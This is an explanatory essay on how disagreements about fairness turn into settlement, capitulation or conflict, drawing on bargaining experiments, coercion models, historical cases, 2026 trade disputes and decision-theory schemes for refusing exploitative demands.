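A third party can help by choosing one of the conspicuous lines. Hume imagines a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrelling over three bottles of wine, one Rhenish, one Burgundy and one port. He says an umpire who wanted to look impartial would naturally give each man the wine of his own country. That division stands out so clearly that nobody could accuse the umpire of favouritism. An umpire in the Falklands dispute would have had to choose between two respectable principles, and the loser could have gone on citing the other one. His ruling might still have become a focal point, as Friedman thinks any agreement does, but only if both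 governments had been willing to ask him for it.

### Judgements that favour oneself

When several lines are plausible, people tend to be most convinced by the one that benefits them. Before the bargaining, Bolton and Karagözoğlu asked their participants what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The table lists the answers as judgements of fairness. They were private, so participants could not have been exaggerating to impress the other side. Nearly everyone named a share between 50 and 75 per cent for the high performer, but high performers named a larger share than low performers did.

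Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a similar pattern in an older experiment about pay. Participants heard that someone who had worked seven hours had received $25, and had to say what someone who had worked ten hours should get. Those who were told that they had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, while those who were told that they had worked the seven said $30.29. Equal hourly pay would have been $35.71 and equal total pay $25, so the first group's average was close to equal hourly pay and the second group's was about halfway between the two.

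People can also disagree in this way about what happened. In a 1954 study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a football game between their colleges and counted the fouls. Students from each college counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did. Two neighbours could therefore agree exactly where the line was and still disagree about who had crossed it.

Early studies found that pairs with more biased expectations were less likely to settle. But the bias might not have caused the failures to settle, because stubborn people might both overrate their case and refuse to compromise. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock and three colleagues, separated these explanations by varying when people learned which side they were on.

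Each pair read the same 27 pages from a real Texas case about a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000, and knew that they had the same information. They guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a bonus for being close, and said what they thought would be fair. Then they had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes both made an offer, and if the offers didn't meet, each paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never settled, the driver had to pay the judge's award, which was $30,560. Some participants learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before they read the case, and others only after they had read it and written down their judgements.

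The experiment varied when people learned their roles because, as Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. Pairs who knew their roles from the start were less likely to settle than those who learned them later. Once the researchers allowed for differences in judgement, the timing no longer seemed to matter. This suggests that knowing one's role early prevented settlements mainly by biasing how people read the case.

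Babcock and colleagues later gave the same case to 98 business students, all of whom knew their roles before reading it. They asked some students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Nine of the 26 pairs who made no list failed to settle (35 per cent), compared with one of the 23 pairs who did (4 per cent). Among pairs who made no list, the motorcyclist's guess about the award was on average about $21,800 higher than the driver's. Listing weaknesses reduced this difference to about $4,700 and halved the average pair's legal fees.

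Wrong guesses about the judge don't fully explain why pairs failed to settle. A pair who never settled paid $50,000 in fees between them, so at the beginning some settlement would have looked better to both than waiting for the ruling, unless their guesses differed by more than that. The average difference among the pairs who failed was $41,800, so at least some of them passed up such a deal. They may have held out in the hope that the other side would give in, until there were few fees left to save. They may also have refused offers that seemed unfair. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* quotes George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, as saying that people are often willing to take a loss rather than accept a payoff they consider unfair. If so, these students behaved rather like the sleeper who won't pay a racketeer, even though the other side was a fellow student who had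 read the same 27 pages.

Listing weaknesses may not work as well outside the classroom. The instructions told students that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their case, so some may have guessed what the researchers wanted to see. Real lawsuits also involve lawyers with their own interests and defendants who worry about setting a precedent. But simply telling people about the bias had no effect in earlier work by the same researchers. Participants expected the other side to be biased but thought that they themselves were immune. In a theoretical model in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, ultimatum bargaining breaks down when the person making the offer doesn't understand his own bias.

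Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, provide some evidence from real negotiations. They asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own. Negotiators use such comparisons to argue about what teachers should earn. Teachers earned more in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed, and strike activity was higher where this difference was larger. As Autor points out, this was not an experiment, and the negotiators may have chosen their answers strategically. Something else, such as years of bad relations, could also have caused both the different lists and the strikes. However, the result fits those of the laboratory experiments, which could rule out some of these explanations.

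More information seems to be a poor remedy for this kind of disagreement. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports experiments in which failure to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of fairness were more biased. Giving people background information made the bias worse, while bargaining reduced it. A likely reason is that more information gives each side more favourable facts to choose from. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) likewise concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Talking therefore seems to help, especially if people have to consider the arguments against their own side.

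The prospect of a third party's decision may not help much, because each side expects the third party to agree with it. The students in the lawsuit all knew that a judge had already ruled, and many still failed to settle. Relying on a court can also be expensive. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* cites a study of asbestos lawsuits in which only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent reached the plaintiffs. A judge who told both sides early roughly what he would award should help more, since they would have less to disagree about.

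The parties would do better still to agree on a line before any of them knows which side of it he will be on. The whaling captains could do this with their rule for disputed whales because any captain might end up on either side of a dispute. The sleeper and the hobbyist can't do this because they already know who owns the trumpet.

Hume's solution was to adopt rules that leave little room for judgement. He thought people were too "partial and passionate" to agree on who could make the best use of a thing, even if giving it to that person seems best. A rule that favours whoever had it first gives them less to argue about. But in the Falklands dispute, Britain and Argentina relied on different simple rules of this kind, each using the one that gave it the islands.

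## When does disagreement end in capitulation, and when in escalation?

Nearly all of Bolton and Karagözoğlu's pairs reached an agreement despite disagreeing about what was fair, whereas Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands. One reason the outcomes differ is that parties who draw the line in different places also disagree about how much they would give up by yielding.

### Four combinations of perceptions

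Suppose A demands 2 from B (the numbers here are invented). If B refuses and A presses the demand, they fight. Each loses 5 in the fight, and A gets nothing and never asks again.

Suppose B thinks A is asking for a one-time price. B would lose 2 by paying and 5 by fighting, so he pays. Now suppose B thinks A is demanding yearly tribute. B cares less about later payments than about today's, and counts each year's payment at 0.8 of the one before, a figure economists call a discount factor. Paying every year would then cost him 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10. That is twice what he would lose by fighting, so he fights, although A has asked for the same 2.

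A reasons in a similar way. If he wants a single payment, he gains 2 when B yields and loses 5 when B fights, so he should press the demand only if he thinks the chance that B yields is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent). If he thinks B owes him 2 every year, as a tenant owes rent, B's yielding is worth 10 to him, while a fight still costs him 5. He then presses if he thinks the chance is above one third. Someone who believes he has a standing right will therefore press it at odds that would deter someone who wanted a single payment.

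| | B sees a single price | B sees recurring tribute |
|---|---|---|
| **A wants one payment** | Agreement: B pays 2 | A fight if A puts the chance that B yields above 5/7; otherwise A drops the demand |
| **A thinks he is owed 2 every year** | B pays 2 the first year; a fight if A presses again | A fight if A puts the chance that B yields above 1/3; otherwise A drops the demand |

When A thinks he is owed a yearly payment and B sees a single price, both believe at first that they have agreed. B thinks he has bought peace for 2, while A thinks B has capitulated and acknowledged a yearly debt. The first payment probably also makes A more confident that B will yield again. If they fight in the second year, B has lost 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, more than he would have lost by fighting at once. A has lost 2, so he would have been better off not asking.

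If A wants a single payment but B expects repeated demands, they may fight over a sum that B would gladly have paid if he had believed A would never demand more.

In the table, B never capitulates as he would understand it, because he fights whenever he thinks the demand is coercive. If a fight cost him 12 instead of 5, he would pay even when he saw the demand as tribute, since the payments would cost him only 10. That would be capitulation, and A might never learn that B regarded him as a racketeer.

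A and B can avoid a fight without agreeing about the line, as long as A knows where B puts it. If A knows that B will fight, he gains nothing by pressing for the money, even if he is sure that B owes it to him and still resents not being paid.

### Doubt and secrecy

B will often be unsure whether A intends to make another demand. If B can pay once and still refuse the next demand, paying costs him 2 now, plus 4 in today's terms if A returns and they fight. He should therefore pay unless he puts the chance of a second demand above three quarters. But if paying once would leave him unable to refuse later, as Friedman's farmer feared when he gave up his only stopping place, a second demand means paying every year. B should then fight if he puts the chance above three eighths. A victim who doubts he could refuse later therefore has more reason to fight now.

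Secrecy can determine whether B pays or fights. Suppose three neighbours would each demand 2 from B if they saw him pay A 2. A public payment would then cost him 8 in total, and he would rather fight, while a secret payment would still cost 2. Victims are therefore more likely to pay an extortionist who can keep the payment secret. But a secret fight wouldn't deter the neighbours, because they wouldn't know that B had refused.

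### Power and hidden resolve

The example fixes A's demand at 2, but people who threaten others usually choose how much to ask for. The political scientist Todd Sechser models that choice in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. A coercer demands a share of something worth 1 that the target owns. If the target refuses, they fight a war. The winner takes everything, and both sides suffer losses from the fighting, whoever wins. The target will accept any demand up to the coercer's chance of winning plus the target's losses from the fighting. A coercer who knew both figures would demand exactly that much, and there would be no war.

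War becomes possible when the coercer doesn't know how much the target minds fighting. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and a war would cost the coercer 0.1. It would cost a tough target 0.1 and a weak one 0.2. The coercer can demand 0.6, which either kind of target will accept, or 0.7, which only a weak one will. In Sechser's model he asks for more if he puts the chance that the target is tough below

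(weak target's cost − tough target's cost) ÷ (coercer's cost + weak target's cost)

which here is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third. Below that point the extra 0.1 is worth the risk of a war.

A stronger coercer wins 60 per cent of the time, and war reduces his payoff by only 0.05, compared with 0.15 for a tough target and 0.3 for a weak one. His two possible demands rise to 0.75 and 0.9, and he makes the larger one whenever he thinks the chance that the target is tough is below 43 per cent. If that chance is equally likely to take any value from zero to 100 per cent, his threats fail 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for the weaker coercer. The stronger coercer does better on average but also starts more wars, because he can demand more.

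Sechser supports this surprising result with evidence that threats by states with an advantage in nuclear weapons tend to fail more often. He also cites a database of 210 coercive episodes between 1918 and 2001, but says it shows that threats succeed less often when the target has the military advantage. That is the conventional view and contradicts his argument, so he may have misworded the finding. Strong states' threats may also fail more often because these states make more threats in disputes that were already hard to settle.

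By the same logic, threats succeed more often against targets with a reputation for toughness, because coercers ask them for less. A government that gives in therefore isn't necessarily weak. The other side may have feared it and so demanded unusually little.

Sechser then adds the possibility of a second dispute. A weak target who accepts a large demand reveals that he is weak, so the next demand will be large too. If he fights, the coercer takes him for a tough target and asks for less next time. In the even contest above, if the second dispute is worth 0.8 today, a weak target who would have accepted a demand of 0.7 in a single dispute will accept no more than 0.62. Like B, he is harder to coerce when he expects more demands, but he refuses because of what paying would reveal, while B refused because the payments added up. Sechser concludes that a coercer who can credibly promise to stop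 will succeed more often. However, a more powerful coercer probably finds such a promise harder to make.

His model is heavily simplified. The target can't make a counter-offer, no third party can step in, and the winner of a war takes everything. The model also assumes that the disputed thing belongs to the target and that both sides know it. Wars still happen, even though nobody disagrees about what is being demanded from whom. Hidden resolve and disagreement about the line are therefore separate causes of escalation, though they can easily occur together.

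### Finland in 1939

Sechser's main case is the Soviet Union's campaign against Finland. In the autumn of 1939 Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a possible German attack through Finnish territory. His demands included a naval base at Hanko, a new border on the Karelian isthmus, and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. He hoped to avoid a war, which would have distracted his army and might have brought in Britain, France or the United States.

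The Soviet negotiators spent months trying to find out how much Finland would concede. At one point they went over a map asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw what they were doing and refused to answer, since each answer would have helped the Soviets decide how much to demand. Stalin moderated his demands several times and received counter-offers he could have accepted. But he thought the Finns wouldn't dare to resist and that he could easily beat them if they did.

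Stalin attacked Finland on 30 November 1939. Finland held out for more than three months, then gave up more land than he had first demanded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers and badly damaged the Red Army's prestige. Sechser thinks each side pressed its position too far.

That is a fair verdict if we look only at the territory Stalin asked for. But the Finns also had to judge whether he wanted only to secure Leningrad or would make further demands later. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Finland lost land but remained independent. The Finns couldn't have known these outcomes in November 1939, and the comparison doesn't prove that Stalin had the same plans for them. But if they thought there was even a moderate chance that he did, the concessions would have looked far more dangerous to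 them than to someone who considered only the territory.

Stalin's confidence mattered as well. Slantchev and Tarar (2009), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, analyse a model in which a satisfied state makes an offer to a dissatisfied one without knowing how strong it is. They also find four combinations:

| | Dissatisfied state is weak | Dissatisfied state is strong |
|---|---|---|
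| **The other state expects a strong opponent** | Peace: generous offer accepted | Peace: generous offer accepted |
| **The other state expects a weak opponent** | Peace: small offer accepted | War: small offer rejected |

War requires optimism on both sides. Suppose the dissatisfied state wins 70 per cent of the time if it is strong and 40 per cent if it is weak, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The other state will risk the small offer unless it thinks the chance of a strong opponent is above 60 per cent. The generous offer always secures peace, but it concedes more than necessary if the opponent turns out to be weak.

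Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism cannot explain wars between rational states. Slantchev and Tarar reply that Fey and Ramsay's proof assumes that one side can impose peace on an opponent who would do better by fighting. The reply seems right, because parties who say "let's not fight" have no agreement until they also have terms that each prefers to fighting. This matters when one side regards a demand as tribute, since a target who expects endless demands may prefer war to terms that the other side sincerely thinks are mild.

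### Being known as someone who will not yield

Sechser's weak target fights to appear tough. Robert Frank argues that actually being tough can be an advantage, and Friedman used this argument to explain the stubborn householder.

In the example, suppose A wants only a single payment. Once A has pressed his demand, B is better off paying 2 than losing 5 in a fight. But if everyone knows that B will pay, everyone who can make the demand will, and B will lose 2 each time. If they know he will fight regardless, most will leave him alone. He does better this way as long as fewer than 40 per cent of them press the demand anyway, because 40 per cent of 5 is 2.

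Like any refusal, stubbornness protects B only if others know about it in time. It also gives B no advantage against someone equally stubborn who disagrees about what B owes. A may be known for always collecting his debts and B for never paying tribute. If A thinks he is demanding a debt and B thinks the demand is for tribute, the stubbornness that normally protects each of them makes it harder for either to stop.

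The Falklands War of 1982 looks like a case of this. About 1,800 people lived on the islands, and the war killed 255 British servicemen, 649 Argentines and three islanders. If Friedman is right, Britain was defending its other boundaries too, while the Argentine government thought it was recovering its own territory. This matches the bottom-right cell of the first table, where A presses a standing right and B sees the first of many losses.

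But Argentina would have invaded only if it thought Britain was fairly likely to yield, and Britain had given it some reason to think so. In 1981 the British government announced that it would withdraw the one naval patrol ship it regularly kept in the area. Britain turned out to be very stubborn, but because it hadn't looked stubborn, it ended up fighting without getting the benefit of Frank's bargain, which is deterring the attack. It is hard to say whether the war deterred anyone later. Spain, for example, hasn't invaded Gibraltar since, but it probably wouldn't have anyway.

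### How a norm against yielding shrinks the concession

A whole public can be stubborn too. The economist Sebastian Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, published a model in September 2026 in which one country threatens another with a trade crisis in order to extract a concession. The crisis would cause shortages and lost exports on both sides, and voters and firms would press their governments to end it. Let Lᵢ be the political pressure on the defending country and Lⱼ the pressure on the coercer. Kranz takes the crisis as the disagreement point and applies Nash's product rule. The defender's concession is then

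x = ½ (Lᵢ − Lⱼ)

The defender pays half the difference between the harm a crisis would do to it and the harm it would do to the coercer. If the crisis would hurt the coercer as much as the defender, the coercer gains nothing by threatening and never makes the threat.

A norm against giving in to coercion lowers Lᵢ. Kranz represents the norm by a number αᵢ between 0 and 1, the share of normal supplies people will do without before blaming their government. Suppose a country normally uses 100 units of important goods and would have 70 in a crisis. It loses no exports, and the pressure on the coercer is 10.

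| Strength of the norm (αᵢ) | Pressure on the defender (Lᵢ) | Concession (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 − 70 = 30 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 90 − 70 = 20 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 80 − 70 = 10 | 0 |

If people will tolerate losing a fifth of their supplies, the coercer has nothing to gain by threatening them. A crisis would still leave them 30 units short, and the norm changes only how much of that shortage they hold against their own leaders. A country can get the same protection by producing more at home or buying from reliable partners, and Kranz describes targets for such supplies as a substitute for the norm. He focuses mainly on the targets, which he proposes to meet by making importers buy certificates that exporters earn.

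The model predicts the size of a concession but not the chance of a fight, because in it the parties always settle on the formula's answer. To do that, they have to know the strength of the norm. A coercer who thinks αᵢ is 0 when it is really 0.2 will demand 10 from a country that is willing to give nothing, and may start a crisis that hurts both.

Kranz also assumes that the norm applies whenever a rival makes a threat. But people will make sacrifices to resist a demand only if they see it as coercion. If half the country thinks its government merely bungled a trade negotiation, the norm will be weaker than surveys about standing up to bullies suggest. A coercer therefore has good reason to call its threats negotiation, and the target's leaders have good reason to call them coercion, whatever either side really thinks.

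### Tariffs between the United States and Canada

Governments are now having this argument about American tariffs. In July 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told lawmakers that tariffs were negotiating tools, according to IANS's *Trump Uses Tariffs as Trade Weapon* (2026). He cited as evidence 19 framework or reciprocal deals with economies that produce 32 per cent of world output.

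Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had spent much of the year urging middle-sized countries to resist economic coercion. *Carney warned about economic coercion* (Gillies, 2026) reports that in August Canada walked out of talks with the United States because Carney thought the Americans were asking too much in return for lower tariffs. The next day the United States imposed 50 per cent duties on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. Carney announced that Canada would retaliate dollar for dollar from 8 September.

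Canada had been willing to bargain under the threat of tariffs, so Carney evidently didn't think he had to refuse every American demand. He said the Americans had added language in the final hours that would have restricted Canada's trade deals with other countries, and called this "a question of sovereignty". The worked example suggests another reason to treat that clause differently from a payment. A country with fewer trading partners has less to fall back on in its next dispute with the United States, so accepting the clause could have made later demands larger and harder to refuse. American negotiators may have seen the clause as one more term in a package.

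Elhauge's test, whether the United States would have imposed the tariffs if it had been unable to demand anything in return, doesn't settle who is right. The Business Times' *For Trump, doubling down on tariffs is about power, not popularity* reports that President Trump uses tariffs to wring concessions from foreign leaders, but also to raise money, to get companies to build factories in America and to please blue-collar voters. He might have imposed some tariffs on Canada for those other reasons. To that extent he was giving a warning, and beyond that a threat, but nobody outside the White House can say how much of the tariffs he would have imposed anyway.

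Other governments have responded differently to similar pressure. When the United States proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners in November 2026, Japan and Singapore protested but signalled that they would rather negotiate than retaliate, according to Business Standard's *US trading partners respond to tariffs with anger, protest and diplomacy*. Brazil, which faced a tariff increase from a separate investigation, said it would "not yield to this kind of threat". These countries differ in how much they would lose in a trade war, so we can't tell from their replies alone whether each saw the demand as bargaining or coercion. A government that sees coercion but would lose too much by retaliating has good reason to call its capitulation a negotiation.

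The European Union's position is ambiguous in the same way. The November proposal would put a 15 per cent tariff on its goods. Frankl (2026) reports in *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* that the European Commission firmly rejected the American claim that Europe produces too much, but asked only that the United States keep to the 15 per cent ceiling the two sides had agreed in July 2025. The ceiling was a bargain compared with the higher tariffs that Trump might have imposed without a deal, but closer to tribute compared with the tariffs Europe faced before he returned to office.

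### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has tried to draw the line between bargaining and coercion in law. Under Article 2 of its Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), economic coercion exists when a country outside the EU applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change, stop or refrain from a particular act, "thereby interfering in the legitimate sovereign choices of the Union or a Member State".

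The definition depends on purpose. A tariff is coercion if a country imposes it to get a European law repealed and that law was a legitimate sovereign choice, but not if the country only wants to raise revenue. The word "legitimate" causes most of the difficulty, because it makes the baseline a matter of rights, as it was for Wertheimer. The regulation lists factors including how severe the measure is, whether the country has a pattern of interference, whether it has an internationally recognised concern, and whether it seriously tried to settle the matter first. These factors are sensible, but two honest officials could weigh them differently, which is the kind of vagueness Schelling warned against.

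The procedure is also slow. The Commission, the EU's executive, normally has up to four months to examine a case. The Council, where the member states vote, then normally has up to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has occurred. After that, the Commission talks to the other country and has up to six months to assess whether countermeasures are justified. It can then be up to three months before the measures take effect. If every stage took its full normal time, the EU would respond after about 15 months, although the rules allow longer delays and some shortcuts in urgent cases.

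Under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, countermeasures must not exceed the injury to the EU, and the Commission has to repeal them if the coercion stops before they take effect. If the other country has only made a threat, the countermeasures apply from the day it carries out that threat. This makes the instrument a conditional threat with a visible trigger, but only after the member states have agreed that the other country is engaging in coercion.

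As of November 2026 the EU had never used its anti-coercion instrument. denar.mk's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, relaying a Politico report, says that the European Parliament called for its use in January, after Trump threatened to annex Greenland, a Danish territory. The Commission tried to negotiate instead, and Trump later softened his threats. We can't tell whether the possibility of countermeasures influenced him. Nor does the lack of use show whether the instrument works, since it would go unused if it deterred coercion perfectly and also if nobody took it seriously.

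The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* suggests that the voting rule is a large part of the problem. The Council can find that coercion has occurred only by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Lukas Schaupp's paper counts 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against member states since 2016. Even the broadest episode directly targeted or exposed only seven member states, and 12 don't appear in the data at all. The regulation dates from late 2023, so the EU couldn't have used it in the earlier episodes. The pattern is still a problem, because most governments voting on whether a neighbour is being coerced are not targets themselves, while all of them might suffer from a trade war.

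Schaupp proposes that the Commission should decide whether coercion has occurred, while the member states keep control over the response. Under the present rule, a government that fears retaliation can avoid deciding on a response by voting against a finding of coercion. Three days later, in *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue that Europe already has the tool it needs against economic coercion and that the real constraint is political. If so, a faster procedure might mostly reveal sooner that the member states are unwilling to act.

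France and Germany want a new instrument that would let the Commission impose countermeasures unless a qualified majority voted to block them. Hesitant governments can now stop a response by withholding their support, but under the new instrument they would have to organise to block it. Global Times' *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the instrument, with the working name "ReadyEU", could shut certain foreign goods and services out of the EU's market. The Commission plans to present its proposal on 9 December 2026.

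In Frank's terms, the EU would be trying to look more stubborn by making it harder for itself to yield. That should discourage governments that know they are coercing Europe, but China, the plan's main target, doesn't accept that it is doing so. It says its trade surplus is a natural result of specialisation, and by early November it was already threatening to retaliate, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026).

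## Can an agent refuse threats and still deal with honest disagreement?

If the European Union becomes harder to coerce, it could end up in a trade war with a government that sincerely thinks it is bargaining. The sleeper runs a similar risk whenever he turns a neighbour down. Both need a policy that makes greedy demands unprofitable without turning every honest disagreement into a fight.

### Deals that are worse for both

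Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, proposed such a policy in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Two players, Alice and Bob, play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets 5. They can read each other's plans and bind themselves to a deal. Without a deal, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so over the four rounds they get 8 each, written (8, 8) with Alice's payoff first. Full cooperation would give them (12, 12).

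Suppose Alice considers a payoff of 12 each fair. Bob offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth if Alice cooperates in all four, which would give her 9 and him 14. Alice would still gain by accepting, but Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse, because if people can predict that she accepts such offers, nobody will make her a better one.

Bob may not be greedy, though. He may sincerely believe that (12, 12) favours Alice and that (11, 13) is fair. If Alice lets him have 13, she rewards everyone who claims to believe something similar. If both insist, they get (8, 8). Yudkowsky suggests that they could settle for something like (10, 11). Bob then gets less than the 12 he could have had on Alice's terms, so his demand gains him nothing. Alice also gets less than the 11 she could have had on Bob's terms. Each can still think the other unreasonable, but both get more than the 8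 they would have had without a deal.

To apply this, each side draws up a list of outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it thinks fair. Alice's list might begin (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Both of them do worse at each step, so Bob never gains by rejecting her first offer. Bob draws up a similar list, and Yudkowsky expects the two lists to meet somewhere unless one side has a very skewed idea of fairness. If they don't meet, there is no deal.

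The steps have to hurt the other side even after we count its alternatives. A seller might punish a buyer who insists on an unfairly low price by selling him only half the paperclips he wants. But if the shop next door does the same, he gets all the paperclips he wants at the low price. The scheme also doesn't define fairness, because Yudkowsky assumes that each side already has a rule for it, such as Nash's product rule or the ROSE value.

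### Armstrong's version

Stuart Armstrong replied with a less wasteful scheme, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. Alice thinks Bob deserves 12 and Bob thinks Alice deserves 11, so the result is (11, 12), which both prefer to (10, 11). Neither can gain by exaggerating what they deserve, because each one's idea of fairness limits only what the other receives.

But this also means that Alice can make Bob lose 3, while losing nothing herself, by deciding that he deserves only 9. A spiteful player might do this for fun, and a calculating one could threaten to do it unless Bob gave her something. One reader replied that every scheme has this weakness, because even if a coin toss decided who dictated the terms, each player could promise to be a kinder dictator in return for a favour. That is true, but under Armstrong's scheme a player loses nothing by carrying out the threat,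 while under Yudkowsky's a player who shifts her idea of fairness in her own favour also gets a worse deal herself.

Yudkowsky's own objection was about pushovers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one player in 20 will let the other have 14. Under Armstrong's scheme, someone who claims 14 still gets 12 from everybody else, so he loses nothing by trying. Soon everyone has a reason to claim 14 and concede 9, and when two such people meet, they get 9 each, barely more than with no deal. To prevent this, the other 19 players have to give him less than 12 when he claims 14. The claim brings in an extra 2 from one player in 20, or 0.1 per meeting on average, so each of the others must take away a little more than 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105.

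The penalty can therefore be small if pushovers are rare. As both players' penalties shrink towards zero, Yudkowsky's scheme turns into Armstrong's. A larger penalty deters better, but it also makes two people who honestly disagree waste more.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky later described a randomized version in a long work of online fiction. It works even in the ultimatum game, where any refusal leaves both players with nothing. Suppose they are dividing $10, the responder thinks an even split is fair, and the proposer wants to keep $6. If the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/6, the proposer gets slightly less on average than the $5 he would have gotten by offering half.

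If the proposer wants to keep *c* dollars, where *c* is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/*c*. The table shows the results at the limit.

| Proposer keeps | Chance that the responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
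| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A small disagreement wastes a sixth of the money, and a large one wastes nearly half. The responder bears almost all of this loss, but he still does better than someone who rejects every unfair offer and gets nothing. A proposer who sincerely thinks he deserves $6 should still offer $5 if he knows the responder's policy.

How often a party can yield to an unfair demand without encouraging it depends on what the other side gets without a deal. Suppose the sleeper thinks $50 is a fair price for silence, and the hobbyist, who values playing at $40, demands $70. The hobbyist would gain $10 at the fair price and $30 at his own, so the sleeper can agree to $70 just under a third of the time without giving him a reason to demand more than the fair price. If the sleeper instead uses the ROSE value of $40 as the fair price,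 a fair deal leaves the hobbyist no better off than playing, so the sleeper has to refuse any price above $40 every time.

The sleeper can even pay the racketeer occasionally without making the demand profitable. The racketeer gets nothing if he makes no demand. If he demands $50, he gains $50 when the sleeper pays and loses $10 when he has to get up and play, so he loses money on average if the sleeper pays less than one time in six. However, this works only if the racketeer does play after a refusal. If he can go back to bed instead, any chance of payment makes the demand profitable. The sleeper also has to know roughly what playing costs the racketeer, and someone who knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs should always refuse.

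When a fight would be disastrous for both sides, a party can yield much more often. Suppose two drivers are playing Chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gets 2 on average, which both consider fair. A crash costs each of them 100. Now one driver commits himself to going straight. If the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver gets

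5*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

The driver who threatens not to swerve averages less than 2, the average from tossing the coin, as long as the other driver's probability of swerving, *p*, is below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. If the other driver swerves 97 per cent of the time, the threatening driver averages 1.85, so he would have done better to toss the coin. The other driver averages about −4, compared with −100 if he never swerved.

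The risk looks small, but the driver has to go through with refusing to swerve the other 3 per cent of the time. A government that treated a nuclear ultimatum in this way would be accepting a small chance of nuclear war, and it might well lose its nerve when it was time to refuse. The right percentage also depends on how much the committed driver minds crashing. If he lost only 10 in a crash, the other driver could swerve no more than 80 per cent of the time. Unfortunately, this means one has to refuse most often when the opponent minds a fight least.

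Although the mutual-harm test counts these refusals as threats, the other side can avoid them simply by asking for what the refuser considers fair.

A driver might try to get round the policy by throwing away his steering wheel, so that he can no longer respond to anything. Defenders say that the other driver should treat him as before, because people will throw away their wheels only if it works. The same goes for a company that sends out an employee with no authority to negotiate. But a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that has rolled on to the road by itself. So the driver has to know whether somebody put the obstacle there to influence him, which is close to Elhauge's question of whether the harm would have happened anyway.

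### The mathematical version

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a theorem. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which he doesn't feel exploited, though he may be exploiting others. The players consider only the outcomes in everybody's fair set, and choose one where switching to another of these outcomes can't make one player better off without making another worse off.

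This works only if the sets overlap. The theorem shows that they do if, whatever the others do, each player has some response that leaves him unexploited by his own standards, and if these responses change smoothly as the others' behaviour changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one outcome that everyone accepts.

In one example, two players choose how often to cooperate. We can reproduce its numbers by supposing that cooperation costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so that full cooperation gives each of them 1. Each player thinks he should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always does, which would give him 1.1 and the other 0.8. If he gets less than 1.1, he wants the other to fall short of 0.8 by a tenth as much. When both get the same payoff *x*, this means

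*x* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *x*)

and *x* is about 0.77. Armstrong's rule would have given them 0.8 each. They therefore lose 0.2 each because their claims conflict and only another 0.03 because of the penalty, which seems a modest price for discouraging exaggerated claims.

In another example, one player thinks any outcome is fair as long as he himself cooperates. The other may cooperate fully or take complete advantage of him, and either is consistent with the theorem. The theorem guarantees only that a deal will meet each player's own standard, so a player whose standard is too low can still be exploited. The deal also may not be much better than no deal.

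### When the other side doesn't adapt

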